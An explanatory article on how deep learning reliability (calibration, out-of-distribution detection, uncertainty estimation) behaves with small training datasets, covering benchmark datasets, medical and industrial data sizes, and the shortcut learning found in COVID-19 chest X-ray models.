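# Small training datasets and the reliability of deep learning: how far results from large benchmarks carry over

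## Benchmark datasets, small datasets and the measures of reliability

Deep learning is a form of machine learning that fits a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable parameters, to examples of a task. In image classification, each example is a picture labelled with its class, such as "cat" or "melanoma". Researchers adjust the parameters on a training set and then count the network's mistakes on a test set of other examples of the same kind. They compare methods on public collections of labelled examples, called benchmark datasets. The popular ones hold tens of thousands to more than a million images, whereas a clinic or a factory may have a few hundred.

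That difference matters for safety because a network trained on few examples can be less reliable as well as less accurate. Its confidence scores may no longer match its error rate. It may assign an unfamiliar input to a known class without any warning, or change its answer after a trivial change to the image. Its owner may have too few test examples to detect these failures.

### Three benchmark datasets

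CIFAR10 was drawn from a collection of about 80 million images. Groups at MIT and New York University had built the collection by searching the web for pictures of every concrete English noun in a lexical database and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture was labeled with its search term, and these labels were very unreliable. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, describes how students went through the search results for ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and removed images that did not belong. The students were paid by the hour so that they had no reason to rush, and the research group then checked every label itself. A companion set, CIFAR100, has 100 other classes with 600 images each.

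According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, CIFAR10 was meant for evaluating generative models, which learn to produce images, and only later became a standard test of classification. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, attribute its popularity to its small images and manageable size, which let a network train quickly. They also found that about 3% of the test images had a near-copy elsewhere in the dataset, mostly in the training set. A 110-layer network made no errors on the test images with a copy in the training set, but had an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. They replaced the copies with new images to make a corrected version, ciFAIR-10. The replacement raised the error of six networks by only 0.41 percentage points on average, and just two of the six swapped places in the ranking.

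Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built Fashion-MNIST from the product photographs of Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Zalando's in-house experts had already assigned each product to a category, and a second team had reviewed the assignments. Xiao and colleagues shrank the front-view photographs of 70,000 products to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, leaving out white products because they hardly stood out from the background. They copied the format of MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits, so researchers could reuse their MNIST code by changing only the download address. MNIST had become too easy, with the best networks above 99.7% accuracy. Fashion-MNIST was harder. The best of the simpler classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tried on it reached 89.7%, compared with 97.3% for the same classifier on MNIST.

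ImageNet is far larger, with 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in the full collection (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Its makers queried several search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object. Difficult categories needed more votes than easy ones. Most researchers use "ImageNet" to mean the 1,000-class subset used in a yearly competition from 2010. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the subset's test images by hand and found five wrong labels. The competition made the dataset the standard for large-scale recognition. In 2012 it also showed the strength of deep learning, when a neural network won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up (an answer counted as right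 if the true class was among five guesses).

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Fashion MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| ImageNet (competition subset) | full-size photographs | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 |

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the parent collection of CIFAR10 has since been retracted over sensitive content. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) still uses CIFAR10 as a test case, along with Fashion MNIST.

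Large benchmarks also supply much of the evidence about small datasets through sub-sampling, in which a researcher draws a small random training set from the large one and ignores the rest. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022), in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, reviewed 26 articles on the subject and found that about half had used CIFAR10. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, drew training sets of 1 to 5,000 images per class from CIFAR10 and Fashion MNIST.

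The advantage of this method is that only the number of training images changes, while the task and the 10,000 test images stay the same. It also shows how much accuracy can fall. With 50 training images per class, an ordinary network carefully tuned by Brigato and colleagues reached 55% accuracy on ciFAIR-10. A deeper network of the same family, which Barz and Denzler trained on all 50,000 images, reached about 96%. But a sub-sample of CIFAR10 still has clean labels, classes of equal size and pictures of everyday objects. Brigato and colleagues object that scarcity usually affects specialised data that are hard to obtain or label.

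### Five situations that pass for "little data"

For Brigato and colleagues, learning from a small dataset from scratch means training a network from random parameters on tens or hundreds of samples per class, without any outside data. One of their test cases, built from a public set of skin images, matches the situation of a clinic that wants to tell seven skin diseases apart and has only 80 labelled photographs of each, or 560 in total.

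The clinic could instead start with a network already trained on ImageNet and continue its training on the 560 photographs. This is called transfer learning, and its two stages are pretraining and fine-tuning. How much it helps depends on how closely the two kinds of picture resemble each other. On the skin images, Brigato and colleagues got 75.9% accuracy with pretraining and 69.7% with the best method that didn't use it. On photographs of medieval manuscripts, pretraining did worse, with 75.2% against 77.3%. Satellite images with 13 colour bands do not fit a network built for three, so the researchers had to discard ten bands before fine-tuning.

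Few-shot learning is a similar problem, except that the user also has a large labelled dataset of other classes, called the base set. The clinic might have only one or five photographs of each new disease, but a large labelled collection of photographs of other diseases. The network learns from the base set how to separate classes after seeing a handful of examples, then does the same for the new diseases. A good few-shot result is therefore weak evidence of how well the network would work for a user who has no base set.

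A long-tailed dataset may be large overall but have few examples of some classes. Suppose the clinic has 980 photographs of harmless moles and 20 of a rare cancer. A classifier that labels every photograph "mole" is 98% accurate but misses every cancer. Brigato and colleagues guard against such misleading scores by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, which would be 50% here.

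In the last situation, only labels are scarce. An archive may hold 50,000 photographs of skin, of which doctors have had time to label 500. Semi-supervised methods learn what skin looks like from the whole archive and use the labelled photographs to learn which label goes with which appearance. Brigato and colleagues class this as weakly supervised learning, which also covers noisy and contradictory labels. Krizhevsky used the idea in 2009, training a first layer on about two million unlabelled images before training the classifier on CIFAR10 labels, and this improved recognition.

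A "small" dataset can have few samples per class or few samples in total. A well-known collection of bird photographs has about 30 training images for each of its 200 species, or 5,994 in total. Valdenegro-Toro uses "low-shot" for training sets with fewer than about 1,000 samples in total, which would exclude the bird dataset.

### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Two classifiers with the same accuracy may not be equally safe to use, because accuracy does not measure whether a classifier is less confident when it is wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and a doctor looks at every scan on which its confidence is below 80%. If 150 scans fall below that threshold, including 80 of the 100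 mistakes, the doctor can catch those 80 and the other 20 get through. If a second network is equally accurate but reports 99% confidence on every scan, the doctor sees none of the scans and all 100 mistakes get through.

The confidence comes from the network's last step. The network produces a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to one:

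$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ is the network's answer, and that $p_k$ is its confidence. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the leading class a confidence of 67%, while scores of 4, 2 and 0 give it 87%. Two networks can therefore agree on every answer and differ widely in confidence. The formula also doesn't ensure that answers given with 87% confidence are right 87% of the time.

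Calibration is the name for that property. In the definition of Guo and colleagues, a network is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, the probability of a correct answer among predictions made with confidence $p$ is itself $p$. Of 100 predictions at 80%, about 80 should be right. Since nobody can check every possible value of $p$ on a finite test set, the usual measure sorts predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the $n$ predictions:

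$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose a test set has 100 images, the bins are ten percentage points wide, and all the predictions fall into three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
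| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.055 + 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.08, or eight percentage points. The network is underconfident in the lowest bin, and this adds to the ECE rather than cancelling the overconfidence in higher bins. The top bin is the worrying one for the doctor because it contains eight mistakes in 50 cases, when 95% confidence implies two or three, and the referral rule lets all eight pass. Guo and colleagues suggest that users in high-risk settings also look at the largest single gap, which is 0.11 here.

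"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that more accurate networks can be worse calibrated. On CIFAR100, a five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. The proposed explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by putting more probability on the correct labels, so its confidence keeps rising. The experiments used full-size benchmarks, but a small training set is probably even easier to fit without error.

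A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number before the softmax. Dividing 4, 2 and 0 by two brings the 87% of the earlier example back to 67%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes choosing the number that makes the true labels of some held-out examples, called a calibration set, most probable. Setting these examples aside makes little difference with 50,000 labelled images, but a project with 300 has to take them from its training images.

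A network that is right in 75% of cases and reports 75% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help the doctor decide which cases to take. To be useful, confidence must also be lower for mistakes than for correct answers. The ECE itself is only an estimate and can be inaccurate when the test set is small.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Calibration describes inputs of the kind the network was trained for, but in practice networks also receive other kinds. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird, which it can only label as a cat or a dog. Such an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), and OOD detection is the task of flagging it.

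*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to address classifiers that make errors without warning, and they proposed a simple detector that flags an input when the softmax confidence is low. They evaluated it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen OOD input a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

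Suppose a network's confidence is 98%, 95%, 85% and 70% on four familiar images and 90%, 60% and 40% on three unfamiliar ones. Pairing each familiar image with each unfamiliar one gives twelve pairs. The unfamiliar image has the lower confidence in two of the four pairs that include the 90% image and in all eight of the others, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

The AUROC depends only on how confidence scores are ranked, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are badly wrong. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, which would seriously mislead anyone who took it at face value. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits mostly received even higher confidence.

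Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that the AUROC is poorly suited to cases where one kind of input is much rarer than the other. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that flags 90% of them and 10% of the familiar ones will raise 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) accordingly lists a second common measure, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%.

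The score also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the test uses. The same survey separates far-OOD tests, such as showing house numbers or digits to a network trained on CIFAR10, from near-OOD tests, where the new pictures come from similar classes, such as those of CIFAR100. Near-OOD tests are usually harder. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds an even closer kind, such as the same face with a different expression, and argues that existing benchmarks offer too little assurance for uses where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap this much. Theory supports this concern. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) recalls that no detector can be perfect in general when the two overlap, although it proves more favourable results for inputs that are clearly separate. Valdenegro-Toro's CIFAR10 experiments used house numbers,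 so they are among the easier tests.

Near-OOD tests are easy to get wrong, too. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of documents, far worse than guessing, because a class labelled "unfamiliar" in the test was in the training data. When the researchers left that class out of training, the AUROC for it was 0.911. Their check of 24 standard pairs of datasets suggests that the usual practice of taking the unfamiliar inputs from a different dataset avoids this mistake.

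### Two kinds of uncertainty and two ways to estimate them

Low confidence can have two causes, and only one of them depends on the size of the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. At 32 by 32 pixels, for example, neither a person nor a network can tell some cats from dogs, and more pictures of the same kind would not help, though a better camera might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If a network is trained on five ships, many different parameter settings fit those five equally well but give different predictions for the next one, and further examples would rule most of them out. Gawlikowski and colleagues call the two data uncertainty and model uncertainty, and they also count poor network design and flawed training as sources of model uncertainty.

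A small training set should therefore produce high epistemic uncertainty. A single softmax confidence score cannot reveal it, because the score combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in one number. Most practical methods address this by making several predictions for the same input.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained separately on the same task from different random starting points. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro used five networks.

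Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this when the network is in use and runs the same input through it many times, 50 in Valdenegro-Toro's experiments. The spread of the outputs can then be used in place of the disagreement among an ensemble's networks.

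Suppose the five networks in an ensemble give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.55. Five networks that each give 0.55 have the same average, but their agreement suggests that the picture is ambiguous, while the scattered probabilities suggest that the networks have not learned enough about pictures like it. Formulas based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, quantify this difference. When data are scarce, the networks can agree and still be wrong, because they all learned from the same few examples, which may be unrepresentative.

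## How much labelled data real applications have

In some branches of medical imaging, a training set of one or two hundred patients is normal, according to systematic reviews, which collect every study on a topic that meets stated criteria. *Artificial intelligence in lung cancer diagnostic imaging* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 153 studies from 2018 and 2019 of software that finds, outlines or classifies lung nodules, small lesions that may be cancer. Among the studies that reported the number of training patients, the median was 178. *Predicting Surgical Difficulty in Rectal Cancer Surgery* (Hardacre, Hibbs and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 150 for software that reads MRI scans before an operation.

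Both medians count patients. The same data can look much larger in other units, because a CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, called slices, and one scan may show several nodules. The four lung studies that counted slices had a median of 56,790 slices for training.

The number of patients usually predicts how well a network will do on new people better than the number of images does, because images of one person resemble each other. One rectal cancer study used 644 images from 129 patients, about five each. Its researchers split the data into training and test sets by image rather than by patient, so images of the same person could end up in both, and the network could score well by recognising patients it had already seen.

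A dataset can also have about as many images as participants. Mohammadi, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence*, reviewed 28 studies of injuries to the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. The median training set had 583 images and the median number of participants was about 530, perhaps because many studies counted a whole MRI scan as one image.

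Datasets are smaller still for wearable motion sensors, which record a patient's movements. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Inertial Measurement Units in Medicine*, Smits Serena, Hinterwimmer and colleagues (2025) found a median of about 50 participants across 122 studies. Medians by medical field ranged from 24 in preventive medicine to 103 in ear, nose and throat medicine, but each of these fields had only one study. Neurology, with 79 studies, had a median of 45. The true figures are probably lower, because the review excluded studies with 20 or fewer participants. About three quarters of the models were simpler than deep networks, and simpler models usually need less data.

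| Application | Review | Unit | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, training | Logullo and colleagues | patients | 178 | 7 to 59,880 |
| Lung nodules, training | Logullo and colleagues | images | 888 | 20 to 375,125 |
| Lung nodules, training | Logullo and colleagues | nodules | 1,091 | 94 to 652,612 |
| Rectal cancer, training | Hardacre and colleagues | patients | 150 | middle half 97 to 252 |
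| Knee meniscus, training | Mohammadi and colleagues | images | 583 | 10 to 18,520 |
| Wearable sensors, whole dataset | Smits Serena and colleagues | participants | 50.5 | middle half 33 to 87 |

Other parts of medicine have more labelled data. *Deep learning approaches for classification tasks in medical X-ray, MRI, and ultrasound* (Laçi, Sevrani and Iqbal, 2025) reviews 80 studies. Half used between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, and five used more than 100,000. All five drew on public collections, mostly of chest X-rays. The samples are images, so the number of patients may be much lower. The review excluded papers that were still uncited three months or more after publication, which may have biased it towards larger datasets.

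Datasets have also grown. Kiryati and Landau (2021), in *Dataset Growth in Medical Image Analysis Research*, extracted the number of human subjects from 1,215 papers at a leading conference on medical image analysis. Between 2011–2014 and 2015–2018, the median rose from 26 to 55.5 subjects for MRI and from 18.5 to 36 for CT. After adding the 2019 papers, they estimated that the typical dataset was growing by 27% a year for MRI and 30% for CT. If the MRI trend had continued, a typical paper in 2026 would use about 620 subjects for training and testing together. At one image per subject, that would still be a low-shot dataset by Valdenegro-Toro's limit of 1,000 samples.

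Clinical research seems to lag behind that conference in dataset size. More than a third of the rectal cancer studies appeared in 2024, yet the median study in the whole group had 150 patients.

### Factories, roads and rails

Industrial inspection has somewhat larger datasets. *Deep Learning for Automated Visual Inspection in Manufacturing and Maintenance* (2024) covers 196 papers on software that checks manufactured goods or looks for damage to things in use, such as roads, railway tracks and aircraft. The median dataset had 2,500 samples, and 97% of the papers used supervised learning, which needs a label for every training example. The survey's conclusion that deep networks cannot learn from scratch on so few samples is too strong, because Brigato and colleagues trained them that way on a few hundred, though usually with some loss of accuracy.

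Individual datasets vary widely in size. *Automatic Visual Inspection for Industrial Application* (Ribeiro, Vilaça and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 21,853 images of ball screw drives, which turn rotation into straight-line motion, and another with 399 images of electrical commutators, a part of some motors. Each commutator appears in eight views, so the 399 images show only about 50 parts. A third set has 480 images of just 20 engine blades, which presents the same difficulty as a medical dataset with many images of few patients.

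Some groups have built much bigger collections. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Industrial Defect Understanding with a Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset* (2025) describes IMDD-1M, which its makers assembled over 18 months from public datasets, web searches in three languages and the production lines of partner companies. Pretraining on a broad collection like this may help a network, but it does not supply labelled pictures of the faults in a part that a factory began making last month. *Rough Path Signature-Guided Geometry Augmentation for Few-Shot Industrial Surface Defect Detection* (July 2026) still described labelled defect data as costly to collect, for both metal surfaces and electronic assemblies.

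### Why labels are few

The events that matter most are often rare. *ISP-AD* (2025), which presents a large dataset from a screen-printing factory, attributes the small share of faulty parts in such data to manufacturers' zero-defect policies. If a production line makes one faulty part in 10,000, an engineer who wants 100 pictures of faulty parts has to photograph and check about a million parts. If there are five kinds of fault, that gives 20 pictures of each on average. *A Few-Shot Steel Surface Defect Generation Method Based on Diffusion Models* describes a dataset with only 120 images for each of four kinds of defect, even though its makers had access to real production lines.

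Labels also take expert time. Anyone can say whether a picture shows a cat, so ImageNet's makers could rely on online workers. Kiryati and Landau point out that the accepted standard for most medical images is a reading by a highly qualified radiologist. Before the radiologist sees the images, a clinician usually has to obtain regulatory approval, find suitable ones in the hospital archive and remove identifying details. Adding a thousand patients to a dataset can therefore be unaffordable, even though a thousand more pictures of everyday objects may cost almost nothing.

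A radiologist's reading may be the wrong label. A biopsy is the most reliable test for cancer, but it removes tissue from the patient, so doctors cannot justify one for every spot on a scan. Only eight of the 153 lung studies checked their software against biopsy results, while 80 relied on radiologists. A researcher can therefore have many nodules labelled by radiologists but far fewer confirmed cancers.

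Researchers may be unable to get data that already exists. Privacy rules restrict the sharing of medical images, and companies are reluctant to publish pictures of their faulty products. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) lists this reluctance and the rarity of defects as basic obstacles to collecting real examples. Researchers therefore reuse public data. Almost half of the lung studies used one or both of the same two public databases, so the field had tested its methods on far fewer separate patients than one would expect from the number of studies.

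### Rare classes and groups inside large datasets

A dataset can have many images but few examples of the defects a network must learn to recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a set of 1,344 images of magnetic tiles, of which 952 show no defect. Only 57 show cracks and 32 show frays. Keeping a fifth of the images for testing would leave about 26 images of frays for training. *Integration of Deep Learning Network and Robot Arm System for Rim* reports 270 defects from a project to inspect wheel rims, but 230 were dirt spots and only 15 were dander.

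MVTec AD, a standard benchmark for industrial inspection, has 5,354 images. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) counts 1,258 that show a defect. These cover more than 70 defect types, with an average of fewer than 18 images per type. All of them are in the test set, and methods train only on images of good products, so training requires no labelled defects.

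Cancers are similarly rare among lung nodules. According to Logullo and colleagues, only about one detected nodule in 20 is malignant. At that rate, the median training set of 1,091 nodules would contain about 55 cancers, unless the researchers had deliberately added more.

Groups of people can also be scarce in a dataset, and examples of a rare condition in a scarce group are even scarcer. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 photographs of skin, 2% of which show melanoma, and 5% of its patients have dark skin. If melanoma is equally common in both groups, only 10 of the 200 melanoma photographs show dark skin. If a network failed on those 10, its overall accuracy would barely change, as with the rare cancer in a long-tailed dataset.

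Readers of the lung studies could seldom check for such gaps. Only 41 of the 153 papers reported any patient characteristics, and five gave race or ethnicity. Most of the others used public databases, which may not have included this information, so the researchers may have been unable to tell which groups were rare in their training data.

### The COVID-19 chest X-ray models

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, researchers had huge numbers of chest X-rays, but very few showed the disease. Many groups collected what positive images they could find online, added X-rays of other patients from a different source, and trained a network to tell the two apart. The results looked excellent. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found accuracies between 88% and 99% for the better network designs.

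Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from January to early October 2020 on the diagnosis or prognosis of COVID-19 from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search returned 2,212 papers. They discarded those that were off topic or too poorly documented to reproduce and examined the remaining 61 in detail. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Of the 32 diagnostic models with clear image counts, 19 had fewer than 2,000 training examples.

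Mixing sources was an even more serious problem than the datasets' small size. If every COVID-19 image comes from a website and every other image comes from one hospital, a network can separate the classes perfectly in training by learning any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the film or the cropping. It will also make no mistakes in testing if the test images come from the same two sources. Researchers call such an unintended cue a shortcut.

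Age was one possible shortcut. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a public set of pneumonia X-rays, usually without mentioning that all the patients were between one and five years old. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could do well by telling adults from children. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images and a network could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and nearly 1.

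Public repositories caused further problems because anyone could upload images, and some datasets were assembled from others, which Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". A researcher could combine two datasets without realising that one contained the other, and then test a network on its own training images. This happened in one of the 61 papers, which described the test as independent.

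DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether such networks had learned to recognise the disease or the source of the image. They built one dataset the way the published studies had, and a second in which the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. They kept only front views from the source collections.

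| Dataset | COVID-19 images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408 from 262 patients, taken from publications and websites | 112,120 from 30,805 patients at one US hospital |
| II | 1,596 from 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270 from 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

The positives make up about 0.4% of Dataset I. DeGrave and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, as the earlier studies had, and trained it on this dataset. The network did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on Dataset II, and using simpler models did not eliminate the drop.

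The gap remained after DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish COVID-19 images so that only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease counted as positive. They did this to rule out the possibility that the gap came from a difference in how clear the cases were. Publications tend to show clear cases, whereas the original Spanish labels came from laboratory tests alone, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs.

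They then looked for the shortcuts. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. They also highlighted the edges of the image. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image raised the odds by a factor of about 700, because patients in the COVID-19 images tended to be positioned that way.

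The networks could also learn real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, and it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but also changed the markers and borders. They concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from recognising signs of the disease.

Collecting the data more cleanly helped less than expected. A network trained on Dataset II, which had nearly four times as many positives and drew both classes from one region, also did well on its own test images but poorly on the other dataset. The two Spanish collections still differed in dates and number of hospitals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that shortcut learning extends beyond COVID-19 and that adding data does not necessarily help.

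Researchers pooled the images because labelled data were scarce, but these experiments do not isolate the effect of scarcity. DeGrave and colleagues did not train a network on a few hundred positives from the same hospitals, machines and months as the negatives. Such a network might have been less accurate on its own test set but more reliable elsewhere.

A test at another hospital can reveal many shortcuts, but 47 of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues examined reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data. Testing at another hospital can still miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both the training and test hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex to predict the disease will still pass the test.

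The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where DeGrave and colleagues worked, reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

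## Four views of what few samples mean for safety

Suppose the clinic with 560 labelled skin photographs asks whether it can safely use a network trained on them. Some researchers would warn it not to rely on published rankings of uncertainty methods, because those come from much larger datasets. Others would advise it to start from a pretrained model, so that the number of photographs matters less. Supporters of Bayesian or conformal methods would accept the small dataset if the network can show the doctors which of its predictions may be wrong. Safety engineers would ask how the clinic plans to show that the error rate is low enough.

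### Results from large benchmarks do not carry over

Researchers usually compare uncertainty methods, such as deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, on networks trained on thousands of examples. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field now widely accepts the resulting rankings. These rankings would apply to the clinic only if the methods kept the same order with far fewer training examples.

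Valdenegro-Toro argues that results from large benchmarks do not carry over to small training sets. Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs both depend on the size of the training set, and no method was best at every size. One method measures uncertainty by the distance between an image and the centre of each class. Its usual way of finding the centres failed on small training sets, so Valdenegro-Toro had to replace it. A researcher who worked only with the full CIFAR10 might never have noticed the problem. The practical advice is to choose a method with the size of one's training set in mind.

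Gawlikowski and colleagues argue that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Most methods were developed on CIFAR10, ImageNet and similar datasets, and results on these give little indication of how a method will perform on noisy or low-resolution satellite images. A network that is well calibrated on one dataset may be badly calibrated on another. In 2021 they found no broad comparison of the methods on real applications. Specialists in other fields tended to report that one method had worked on one problem, so readers could not tell whether another would have worked better.

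Zhan and colleagues have since argued that with few training examples, the ranking of methods can depend as much on which examples the researcher happened to draw as on the methods themselves. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) adds that the result of a single run can be misleading even when the uncertainty estimates look well behaved. This is a further reason to distrust published rankings, but it also makes Valdenegro-Toro's advice harder to follow, because the clinic has only one set of 560 photographs and cannot repeat its comparison on many new sets. Zhan and colleagues studied networks that predict numbers, such as the strength of concrete, and leave open whether the same holds for classification.

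### Pretraining supplies what the dataset lacks

A network that classifies photographs has to learn which visual patterns matter and which combinations of them belong to each class. Learning the patterns takes most of the examples, but those examples can come from outside the clinic. An encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features, can learn the patterns from a huge general collection. The clinic then freezes the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and trains only a simple classifier on the numbers. If the encoder gives similar numbers to pictures of the same disease and different numbers to pictures of different diseases, a few photographs of each disease may be enough to train the classifier.

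*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) makes a recent case for this approach. Its main encoders had learned from images and text together, so they could also process the name of a class, which the paper treats as a substitute for a few labelled images. How useful the name is depends on how widely the encoder scatters the pictures of a class and how far from them it places the name. The name helps more when the pictures are widely scattered, because a single photograph is then a poor guide to the class. When the pictures are close together, a few photographs soon become more useful than the name.

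In their experiments, using a better encoder raised accuracy much more than adapting the encoder in a more elaborate way. If that holds generally, the number of labels a task needs should keep falling as encoders improve, even if the clinic collects no more data.

Bensaid and colleagues measured accuracy, but a safety argument also needs evidence of calibration, robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, had already argued that pretraining improves all three. Earlier work had found that networks trained from scratch often matched the accuracy of pretrained ones, and they replied that comparing accuracy alone misses much of the benefit of pretraining.

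In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) aimed to build one model that would be reliable on many tasks without being adjusted for each. They wanted it to estimate its own uncertainty, cope with changed conditions and learn from few examples. They combined large pretrained models with uncertainty methods and tested the result on images and text.

The argument holds only if the encoder has learned the patterns that matter for the task. Tran and colleagues found that pretraining did not improve diagnosis from retina scans, possibly because the scans look different from the pretraining images. A classifier can also learn a shortcut even with a good encoder, as DeGrave and colleagues found with their pretrained COVID-19 network.

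### Few samples are acceptable if the model can warn its users

Supporters of this view accept that a network trained on 560 photographs will probably make more mistakes than one trained on 50,000, but they argue that a mistake does less harm when somebody expects it. Gawlikowski and colleagues write that users can ignore uncertain predictions or pass them to human experts. The small dataset would then take up more of the doctors' time without endangering patients, provided that the network assigns high uncertainty to the cases it gets wrong.

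A Bayesian neural network's predictions should be least certain when it has seen the least data. Ordinary training selects one setting of the network's parameters. A Bayesian method starts with a range of settings that seem plausible before training, called the prior, and weights each by how well it explains the training data. With few examples, many settings keep substantial weight, so epistemic uncertainty is high. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), enough data can remove this uncertainty.

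Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that even large datasets usually leave too much epistemic uncertainty to ignore. They are responding to researchers who have asked why anyone needs Bayesian methods when data are plentiful. If Rosso and colleagues are right, a clinic with 560 photographs has an even stronger reason to measure epistemic uncertainty.

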